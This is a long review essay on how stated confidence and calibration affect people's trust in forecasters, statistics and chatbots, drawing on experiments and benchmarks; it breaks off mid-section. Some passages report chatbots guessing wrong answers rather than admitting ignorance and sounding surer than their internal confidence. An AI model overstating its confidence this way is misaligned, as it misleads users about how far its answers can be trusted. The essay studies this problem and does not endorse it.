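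People can't tell from a single day's forecast whether a forecaster's boldness comes from knowledge, so those who prefer the bolder forecaster are mostly guessing that it does.

According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although this difference disappears when the situation is very certain. Advisers also seem more expert when their confidence varies between predictions, and this can hold even if their average confidence falls. For example, an adviser might make a better impression by stating 55% for one game and 95% for another than by stating 80% for both. System B, which gives every answer 75%, would probably do badly with this audience despite its ECE of 0. Varied confidence looks like discrimination to people who haven't seen the outcomes, but they can't tell whether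 the high probabilities belong to the right answers.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can sound unsure, or can say confidently that the outcome is uncertain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of them, participants predicted that day's basketball or baseball games and could earn money for being right. The researchers gave them good advice based on betting markets and varied its phrasing. Some advisers said the Chicago Cubs would win, some said the Cubs had a 57% chance, and some began with "I am not sure, but". Participants rated, among other things, how persuasive the advice was and how competent and trustworthy the adviser seemed (*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, Chicago Booth Review, 2020).

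Advisers who said they were not sure got clearly lower ratings, but uncertainty in the advice itself usually did not lower ratings. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who prepares population projections for local councils, quotes results showing that participants rated "There is a 57% chance" higher than a flat prediction, "I am X% confident" about the same, and "will probably win" lower. When participants had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave an approximate percentage to the one who claimed certainty. When the second adviser gave the percentage, 82.4% chose that adviser, compared with only 16.2% when the second adviser claimed certainty.

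A plausible but incomplete explanation is that "a 57% chance" attributes the uncertainty to the game, while "I am not sure" attributes it to the adviser. This doesn't explain why "probably" lowered ratings when calling one team "more likely" to win did not, since both phrases are about the game.

The studies also used events that every sports fan knows to be uncertain. Nobody could support a claim that a team will certainly win a nearly even game. The blog's author doubts that people would generally prefer a forecast of 95% to one of 100%, and suggests that the claims of certainty may have lacked credibility. The planners this author works with usually want a single population figure, partly because uncertainty is hard to explain to elected officials, a problem that a sports fan betting a few cents does not have.

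All the advice in the 2018 studies was well calibrated, so the studies do not show that people prefer honest probabilities to exaggerated ones. People's preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was larger, which suggests they may prefer exaggerated ones. An adviser who stated a 57% chance as 75% might well have made the advice more appealing.

Better ratings do not necessarily make people follow advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People first made their own prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with an interval. One group saw a prediction of 146,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United States by a certain date. Another also read that there was a 95% chance of between 140,000 and 158,000. (The actual number was 152,870.)

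In the sports studies, the interval made people about three percentage points more likely to use the adviser's guess instead of their own. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 studies and significant in seven. In the COVID-19 study, the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52. These effects are small compared with people's general reluctance to take advice. In most of the sports studies, participants kept their own prediction more than 60% of the time, even though good advice was more accurate.

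The width of the interval did not seem to matter. When people predicted how others had answered a survey, they chose the adviser's guess 34.8% of the time when it came without an interval, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval. An honest adviser therefore loses nothing by giving a wide range, but this also means that people were not reading the intervals very closely.

### Witnesses who turn out to be wrong

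In the advice studies, most participants gave their ratings before anyone knew who had won. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested how people judge a confident person after seeing that person make a mistake.

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments. In one, 48 students read one of four versions of a court transcript, in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also got a detail wrong, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who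 gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and then they believed the unsure one more.

The reversal appeared in both experiments, which is reassuring because the samples were small. The transcript experiment also found that an unsure witness who had made an error led to about as many guilty verdicts as a confident witness who had not, but the evidence for this is much weaker. With about 12 students per version, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.1 standard deviations even in ratings, so the two witnesses could have differed a lot in their effect.

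MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to an accident. They argue that people treat confidence as a sign of being right only when they lack better information. Once people learn how someone's confidence relates to their accuracy, they rely on that relationship instead, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains whom they believe.

This is the most direct evidence from human advisers that calibration increases trust, but it covers a case where miscalibration is unusually easy to detect. Being absolutely sure amounts to claiming 100%, which a single error refutes. In contrast, a user would need to see about 140 outcomes to notice that a system's 80% answers are right only 70% of the time.

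### Weather forecasts

Using weather forecasts is closer to using an AI system every day, because people see many forecasts and soon learn what happened. *Decisions With Uncertainty*, a review of this research, notes that earlier work on how people reason with probabilities compared their decisions with a rational standard, whereas the weather experiments compare people who receive uncertainty information with people who do not.

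LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes an experiment in which 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salting the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in six, or about 17%. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw advice from a computer system on whether to salt.

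Half the nights had an average forecast error of 3.3°F, and the other half 6.5°F. The table shows results for the 150 people who got the more accurate forecasts first.

| Forecast | Trust (1–5) | Average loss per night compared with the best decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 2.14 | $330 |
| Temperature and advice | 2.21 | $293 |
| Temperature and percentage | 2.58 | $223 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | 2.82 | $205 |

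People who saw a chance of freezing reported more trust and made better decisions than people who saw only the temperature. The difference in trust was large, between 0.6 and 1 standard deviations. Advice without a probability improved neither trust nor decisions, although the computer system applied the 17% rule perfectly.

These results are less relevant to calibration than they seem, because the experiment only compared calibrated probabilities with no probability at all. A somewhat exaggerated probability might have raised trust just as much. Another limitation is that participants were asked how much they trusted the forecast to help them make an informed decision, and a forecast that includes the chance of freezing is more helpful for that than one that doesn't.

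In one half of the experiment, LeClerc made the forecasts less accurate by doubling the spread of possible temperatures and adjusting the chance of freezing to match. The stated probabilities therefore stayed calibrated while the errors in the temperature forecasts doubled. Trust still fell, and it did not fall significantly less among people who saw the probabilities. However, their decisions worsened less than those of people who did not see them.

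The benefit of stating a probability also depended on the order in which people saw the forecasts. Among the 134 people who saw the less accurate forecasts first, stating a probability made no significant difference to trust or decisions, though with about 33 people per format the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Early errors had a lasting effect, as they did in the betting game. These participants later gave the more accurate forecasts a trust rating of 2.36, compared with 2.86 from people who had started with those forecasts.

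Advice based on a good probability can also lose trust even when it follows the best policy. If the best policy is to salt roads at a 17% chance of freezing, most recommendations to salt will be false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a salting experiment in which the ideal advice produced 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations. More cautious advice produced 38 in 56, and participants trusted it less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate, but it came from a small difference in false alarm rates, 64% versus 68%.

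It froze on two of the 11 nights with extra recommendations. At the prices in LeClerc's experiment, salting on all 11 nights would have cost $11,000 and avoided $12,000 in penalties. So people lost trust in advice that served them about equally well, because they noticed the false alarms more than the accidents it prevented.

### Official figures

Readers of official statistics, by contrast, usually can't find out whether a figure was right. An unemployment estimate, for example, comes from a survey, and nobody counts every unemployed person afterwards. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty about such figures reduces trust.

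In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate of 1,484,000. Another added "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third instead added that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Results were similar for the three topics.

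| Text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the report's writers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust, whereas the verbal statement reduced trust in both the number and its source. Combining four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues estimate that a range lowers trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.03, while a verbal statement lowers them by 0.55 and 0.21. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on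 trust in the source.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range had no significant effect on trust among the 1,531 people who answered the survey. These respondents had chosen to take part and were mostly men with university degrees, but the result is more convincing because they were reading real news.

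The difference between the range and the verbal statement may be due to vagueness rather than to the use of words. The verbal statement mentioned uncertainty explicitly without indicating how much there was, while the range showed how much without mentioning it. Readers who see the range learn that the estimate is probably within 5% of the truth, but readers who see only "somewhat higher or lower" may imagine a much larger error. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* also points to vagueness as the cause. It found that format affected people's preferences much less when the words and numbers were equally precise.

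Small changes in format can affect trust. In a third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,200 people a news story about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" lowered trust in the number by 0.10 points on the seven-point scale, which was not significant. Giving the same range as "±99,000" lowered it significantly, by about half a point, which was about as much as the verbal statement did. The difference between the two numerical formats did not recur in a later experiment on migration figures, where neither lowered trust significantly. Writing "an estimated 116,000" had no effect, because readers did not take "estimated" as a sign of uncertainty.

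As in the advice studies, people paid little attention to the amount of uncertainty. In another of the experiments, doubling or halving the range did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed. People trusted the narrowest range slightly more than the middle one, but they also trusted the widest slightly more, though not significantly, so the pattern may be due to chance. If readers react mainly to whether a range is present, an office that published ranges half as wide as they should be would lose no trust until someone exposed the error.

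An average effect can also be near zero because people react in opposite ways. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, cites research in which between 25% and 49% of people thought ranges suggested honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% thought they suggested dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, women with less education found an interval confusing and trusted the information less, while women with more education tended to accept it.

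Van der Bles and colleagues note that it is reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. The fall in unemployment could have been anywhere from 17,000 to 215,000, and readers who trusted the figure just as much after learning this had arguably not taken it in. The best result for an office that wants to keep its reputation would be lower trust in uncertain numbers and steady trust in the people who publish them. Giving the range came close to this across the four experiments, although trust in the numbers fell only slightly.

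### Whether the findings fit together

A common explanation for the differences between these studies is that people reward forecasters for confidence they cannot check, but penalize them for it once they see that the forecasts were wrong.

When people could not check what they were told, they preferred confident witnesses and disliked advisers who said they were not sure. But sports fans preferred a percentage to a claim of certainty, even though they could not check it before the game either. People may have been judging whether the adviser's confidence suited the subject. A witness can be expected to know when someone left a room, but nobody can know who will win a baseball game. This would also explain why reflective thinkers stop favoring moderate confidence when the situation is very certain.

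The second half rests mainly on the witness experiments, in which people saw one obvious error. The weather experiment shows that forecasters who state their uncertainty honestly can still lose trust when their forecasts get worse, even if their probabilities remain accurate. This agrees with Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that observed accuracy affects trust far more than confidence does.

The evidence that a range reduces trust less than vague words do is stronger, since it comes from several experiments with about a thousand people each. It applies to the particular statements that the researchers tested, and the range "±99,000" and the vague phrase "more likely" were exceptions.

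### Machines as forecasters

Some of these findings apply to machines. In 10 of their 12 studies on intervals, Gaertig and Simmons told participants that the advice came from a statistical model. In the other two, the adviser was human. Intervals made both kinds of advice slightly more persuasive. The questions and advice differed between the model and human studies, so the results don't show whether people treat a model's uncertainty differently from a person's.

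One of the studies with a model comes close to testing calibration. In it, 1,205 people predicted the total number of hits in baseball games. Half received a good model's guesses, and the other half received guesses that the researchers had moved up or down by five to eight hits. Both sets of guesses came with a 90% interval that extended nine hits on either side. If totals follow a bell curve around the good model's guess, the interval around the altered guesses contained the result only about two-thirds of the time. All participants had first seen how their model did on earlier games.

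Participants chose the good model's guesses about eight percentage points more often than the altered ones. The interval added about two points, which was not significant, and the accurate interval did not detectably help more than the misleading one, though the study was too small to rule out a difference of several points. People still seem to have noticed the quality of the guesses, but a badly overconfident interval did not noticeably reduce how often they chose a model's guesses.

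The witness result has no exact counterpart in the AI experiments described so far, because Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game did not include a group that saw the same errors with low confidence. The experiments on official figures used government reports and news stories rather than AI answers. The intervals for baseball scores came from a statistical model that does not speak, so they could not show whether people dislike a machine that says "I am not sure" as much as they dislike a person who does.

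## How people judge the confidence of chatbots

Chatbots usually answer in sentences without displaying a probability, so users have to judge how likely an answer is to be right from its tone, length and fluency. A model can therefore have an excellent ECE without its users noticing.

### Three probabilities for one answer

A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and researchers can use these probabilities to calculate a confidence for the whole answer. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For an open question, they can ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability of the word "true". Users usually see no more than the confidence the model expresses in words, such as "90% sure" or "I think", and they form their own estimate from the whole text.

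ECE can be calculated for a chatbot's internal confidence, its stated confidence and a user's estimates of its accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with an internal confidence of 70%, and 70 are right. It says it is "90% sure" of each one, and a user who suspects some exaggeration thinks each is 85% likely to be right. The ECE is 0 for the internal confidence, 0.20 for the stated confidence and 0.15 for the user's estimates. The user's estimates have the same unit as accuracy, so applying the formula to them measures trust calibration.

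To calculate ECE for verbal confidence, evaluators must first convert the words into numbers. If a chatbot's "fairly sure" answers are right 75% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 if an evaluator counts the phrase as 75%, but 0.15 if the evaluator counts it as 90%. Readers interpret the words in their own way, so a published score for verbal confidence only applies to people who interpret them as the evaluator did.

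### What users infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) compares models' internal confidence with users' estimates. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

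The table compares the models with their users. The "matched wording" columns come from a second experiment, described below.

| | ECE: model | ECE: users, ordinary explanation | ECE: users, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: users, ordinary explanation | AUROC: users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
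| GPT-4o (small) | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between model and users the calibration gap, and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap was only 0.024, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three. Measured by ECE, users' confidence in the answers was about as well calibrated as the model's, yet users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

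When users misjudged the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated it. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions from all levels of internal confidence, which made some of the samples unusually hard. The small GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia sample but 85% of the full set, so someone who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did on the sample. But PaLM 2's users had the highest ECE, even though it was right about half the time on both the sample and the full set.

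These models are old, and the gaps may be different sizes in current ones. The researchers offer two untested explanations for why a model's text might sound surer than its internal confidence warrants. One is that developers train chatbots on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that a model that has already committed to an answer may go on to write whatever best supports it.

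In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest contained only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People gave higher estimates when the explanations were longer, but their AUROC did not improve. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. The AUROC was low at every length partly because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence.

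An explanation can also make people surer of their own answers without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles and let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. After the explanation, accuracy was 49%, but the students' confidence in their answers rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

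### When the wording matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model said it was "not sure" when its internal confidence was low and "sure" when it was high. Users' ECE and AUROC improved for all three models. On the trivia questions, users had a lower ECE than the model, probably because the model was underconfident and users didn't underestimate its accuracy when they read the phrases.

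The researchers simulated a chatbot with matched wording by keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, so no participant used such a chatbot. They also chose the cut-offs between phrases that gave the best results on the same data. GPT-3.5, for example, counted as "somewhat sure" only when its confidence was between 65% and 75%. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, users' ECE was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.649, so the improvement was a little over half of that in the table. A further experiment with 81 people and more varied phrasing had similar results, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the table's figures.

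Instructions to sound unsure also sometimes changed the arguments in the models' explanations. On one physics question, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered A. When the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, its explanation ended by giving D as the correct answer. Readers of such an explanation may lose trust because of its reasoning rather than the phrase "not sure".

People's own answers did not improve when their estimates did. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered each question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matched wording helped them recognize doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them.

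ECE has so little influence when wording is matched to internal confidence because the phrases depend only on which side of a cut-off that confidence falls. If a developer recalibrated the model without changing how it ranks its answers by confidence, and moved the cut-offs to match, users would read the same sentences even if ECE fell from 0.15 to 0. Users benefit from the model's discrimination, which the phrases convey. A chatbot like System B, with 75% confidence in every answer, would always use the same phrase.

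### Friendly chatbots

A chatbot's tone can change how much people trust it, even when its answers don't mention its confidence. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, reports a preregistered experiment in which 477 people used what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University). People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar suggest that this style makes people less likely to think of the chatbot as a machine that cannot judge or feel.

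Everyone in the experiment received false information, so we cannot tell whether a conversational style makes people worse at spotting errors or makes them trust everything more. In either case, a company could raise trust by rewriting its chatbot's sentences without improving its calibration. People similarly prefer confident advisers whose claims they cannot check, although confidence, unlike friendliness, implies that the answer is right.

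The experiment also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to verify the answer, some had to click it, and the rest had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those for whom clicking was optional did it. They may have been more skeptical to begin with, so it is hard to say how much the button itself lowered their trust.

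Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked the answers and others never did, so two people could use the same chatbot for months and learn very different things about its reliability.

### What an "85% confident" label means to users

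A developer could avoid some of these problems by displaying the model's confidence next to its answer, but users may not agree on what the number means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

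ECE tests only the first of these meanings. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and is labeled 85%. If the system is calibrated and "right" means free of errors, 85% of such answers contain no errors. A user who reads the label as the share of accurate claims will expect one or two errors in a typical answer, while a user who thinks the chatbot has double-checked will expect none and may not look for any. They would judge the same calibrated system by different standards. Eight young Americans are too few to show how common each reading is, but their different readings show that the label is ambiguous.

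Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American users. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways users checked answers, much less common than looking things up online.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw one of the following:

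- a label stating high or low confidence, either as plain text or in a speech bubble;
- a percentage, which was 85% or 30%;
- icons of sources, with or without a sentence such as "Plant experts agree".

People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Whether the answer was right made almost exactly the same difference. Both effects are small. If people had taken the confidence levels of 85% and 30% literally, their ratings would have differed by much more than 0.15 points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with about 200 people. Participants' confidence in their own decisions was about 0.25 points higher on a 7-point scale when the AI's certainty was high, while the correctness of its advice made a difference of about 0.14 points.

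Indicators that used plain text labels or source icons also earned slightly more trust than percentages, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Percentages may have earned less trust partly because "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence".

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The differences between indicators were no longer significant (p = 0.115), but people who had seen a right answer now trusted the chatbot 1.9 standard deviations more than those who had seen a wrong one. This is not surprising, because an indicator helps people estimate whether an answer is right, and they already knew. They were even told, in the second set of questions, to rate the chatbot "knowing that" its answer was correct or incorrect.

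I would not conclude that confidence indicators stop mattering once people have experience with a system. Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could learn whether confident answers were usually right, which is the main reason to value an indicator over time. The participants also had no decision to make and nothing to lose.

Warren and colleagues found that trust fell more after the reveal when the chatbot had expressed high confidence (0.57 points, averaged over right and wrong answers) than when it had expressed low confidence (0.41 points). They take this as a sign that people judge confident errors harshly. But high confidence probably raised trust before the reveal, and the larger fall may only have canceled that gain. The effect of confidence depended on whether the answer was right (p = 0.025), so there may also be a real penalty for confident errors, but this is weaker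 evidence than the betting game, in which people's bets stayed lower long after the confident errors.

### Probabilities compared with explanations

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a probability helps people catch errors better than an explanation does. They had 100 students solve ten visual puzzles each. One group worked alone, and four groups saw an AI's answer, which was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. One of these four groups saw only the answer. The other three each saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for every possible answer.

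Students corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors when shown the probabilities and 16.2% when shown the written explanation. This is not strong evidence for displaying probabilities, because each group had only 20 people and the figures correspond to about 30 and 13 errors out of 80. Differences among the four groups with an AI were not significant (p = 0.055). The written explanations also came from a different AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, than the probabilities, which came from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. One AI's mistakes may therefore have been easier to spot than the other's.

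Students who saw the probabilities also agreed with fewer of the right answers, 75.8% compared with 84.2% in the explanation group. They solved 60.5% of the puzzles overall, and the explanation group's rates imply that it solved 57%.

The order was reversed in a study of 80 students that used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 provided the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations. Its answers were again right 60% of the time.

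| | Visual puzzles: probabilities | Visual puzzles: AI explanation | Logic questions: probabilities | Logic questions: AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's errors corrected | 37.5% | 16.2% | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Agreement with right answers | 75.8% | 84.2% | 55.0% | 89.2% |
| Reported trust (1–5) | 4.54 | 3.95 | 4.00 | 4.45 |

On the logic questions, students with AI explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 47% for those with probabilities, a significant difference. The paper also reports a significant difference in corrected errors, but it gives the same test statistic for both results, so one is probably a copying mistake.

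The researchers noticed that the probabilities for the visual puzzles were often spread over several answers, while ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions. These probabilities don't help people find the errors, but an explanation can if readers can follow the argument and see where it fails, which is easier with a verbal logic question than with a visual pattern.

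Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups in either study, but with 20 people per group, only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more were likely to show up.

### How often current models guess

Current chatbots differ greatly in what they do when they don't know an answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions in which a model can decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it to compare models and, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

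$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

A model's guessing rate is how often, when it fails to answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In late 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate can also change quickly between models from one company. On an earlier version of the test, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

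A low guessing rate does not make a model the most knowledgeable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must answer about 12% of the questions wrong. It fails to answer 21% correctly, so its guessing rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

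Jackson and colleagues describe the test as a measure of "knowledge calibration", but the guessing rate differs from ECE because its formula does not include confidence. Suppose one model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence in each answer and gets 60 right. It never declines, so its guessing rate is 100%, but its ECE is 0. Another model gets 60 right and 4 wrong, each with 100% confidence, and declines the other 36. Its guessing rate is 10%, but its ECE on the questions it answered is 0.06.

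The rate also doesn't show how many errors a user will see. A model that gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has a guessing rate of 20%. If it learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 50%, even though the user still sees 10 wrong answers and sees 30 more right ones.

Companies use the name "hallucination rate" for different measures. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company soon changed to 2%, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. A difference that large must come mainly from what each company measured.

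A model can guess less often by declining to answer whenever its confidence is low, but it will also withhold some right answers if its confidence doesn't perfectly separate them from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this with a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

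The guessing rate doesn't measure trust either, because the test has no human participants. Users might come to trust a chatbot that admits what it doesn't know, stop using it because it too often declines to answer, or even prefer one that guesses fluently.

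## Whether calibrated probabilities lead to better decisions

ECE might predict how well people decide with a system's help, even if it does not predict how they feel about the system. There is a proof that one kind of user can safely act on a calibrated probability, but it assumes that the user knows nothing else about the case. Most people who take advice from an AI have information or opinions of their own.

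### Users who know only the prediction

The road manager in LeClerc's weather game could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. If it freezes on 20% of the nights with a 20% forecast, not salting costs an average of $1,200 on those nights, so salting is cheaper. The manager reaches the same conclusion by believing the forecast. No other way of using the forecast would do better, because someone who sees only the forecast can't tell those nights apart.

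The general argument is just as short. Write $U(a,1)$ for the payoff of action $a$ if the event happens and $U(a,0)$ for its payoff if it doesn't. Over all cases with a calibrated prediction $p$, the action has an average payoff of

$$p\,U(a,1) + (1-p)\,U(a,0).$$

When predictions are calibrated, a user who takes them literally correctly calculates the average payoff of each action, so the action that looks best is best on average, whatever the payoffs are. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) credits the underlying result to work by Foster and Vohra in the 1990s. A calibrated prediction can still be uninformative, like System B's constant 75%.

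Miscalibration can cost this user money, but the amount depends on the decision as well as on the size of the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. Suppose it freezes on only 10% of the nights with a 20% forecast. A manager who believes the forecast salts the roads and wastes an average of $400 a night. If the forecast is instead 40% and it freezes on 20% of those nights, the gap is twice as large but costs nothing, because salting is the right choice at either probability.

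Hu and Wu give a similar example of a rain forecaster. On half of all days, it predicts a 40% chance of rain, and it rains on 20% of those days. On the other half, it predicts 60%, and it rains on 80% of them. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or higher loses nothing from the miscalibration, but someone who takes one at 30% or higher carries it needlessly on most of the days with a 40% forecast.

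To cover every possible user, Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL). It is the most that any user who believes the predictions could gain on average from recalibrating them, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. They show that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

An ECE of 0.01 therefore guarantees that no such user loses more than 0.02. With an ECE of 0.2, the worst-off user loses between 0.04 and 0.4, but a particular user may lose nothing, so a high ECE does not show that anybody is deciding badly.

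### Users who know something else

Jessica Hullman points out that the proof no longer applies once the user has information that the system lacks. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it, so its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Treatment makes sense when the chance of disease is above 50%. A doctor who relies only on the AI's probabilities treats nobody and misses all 30 sick patients. Another doctor examines the patients, finds a rash on 25 of them, and treats those 25. Of these, 20 are ill, so this doctor treats 5 healthy people and misses 10 sick ones, making 15 mistakes instead of 30.

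*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers the same problem for a doctor who assesses skin conditions from photos. If the doctor has no information beyond what the model uses, calibrated probabilities are enough. But research has long found that statistical models tend to outperform people in that situation, so automating the task would probably give the best decisions. The proof is therefore most convincing for tasks where human judgment adds little, and where a hospital might keep the doctor only for reasons such as liability.

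It is also hard to tell which situation applies. Hullman and colleagues note that until recently few researchers had tried to give organizations ways to check whether their experts have information that a model lacks.

The doctor who sees the rash must also decide how far to move from the AI's 30% estimate. If the AI had already taken the rash into account, the doctor should not move at all. A percentage doesn't show which information went into it, so two doctors with the same calibrated AI and the same observation could reasonably reach different conclusions.

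### Better trust calibration with no gain in accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested whether a stated probability helps people combine their own judgment with an AI's. In the main experiment of *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 72 people used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They did 20 practice cases and then 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, stated as "correct *N* times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that the AI was well calibrated.

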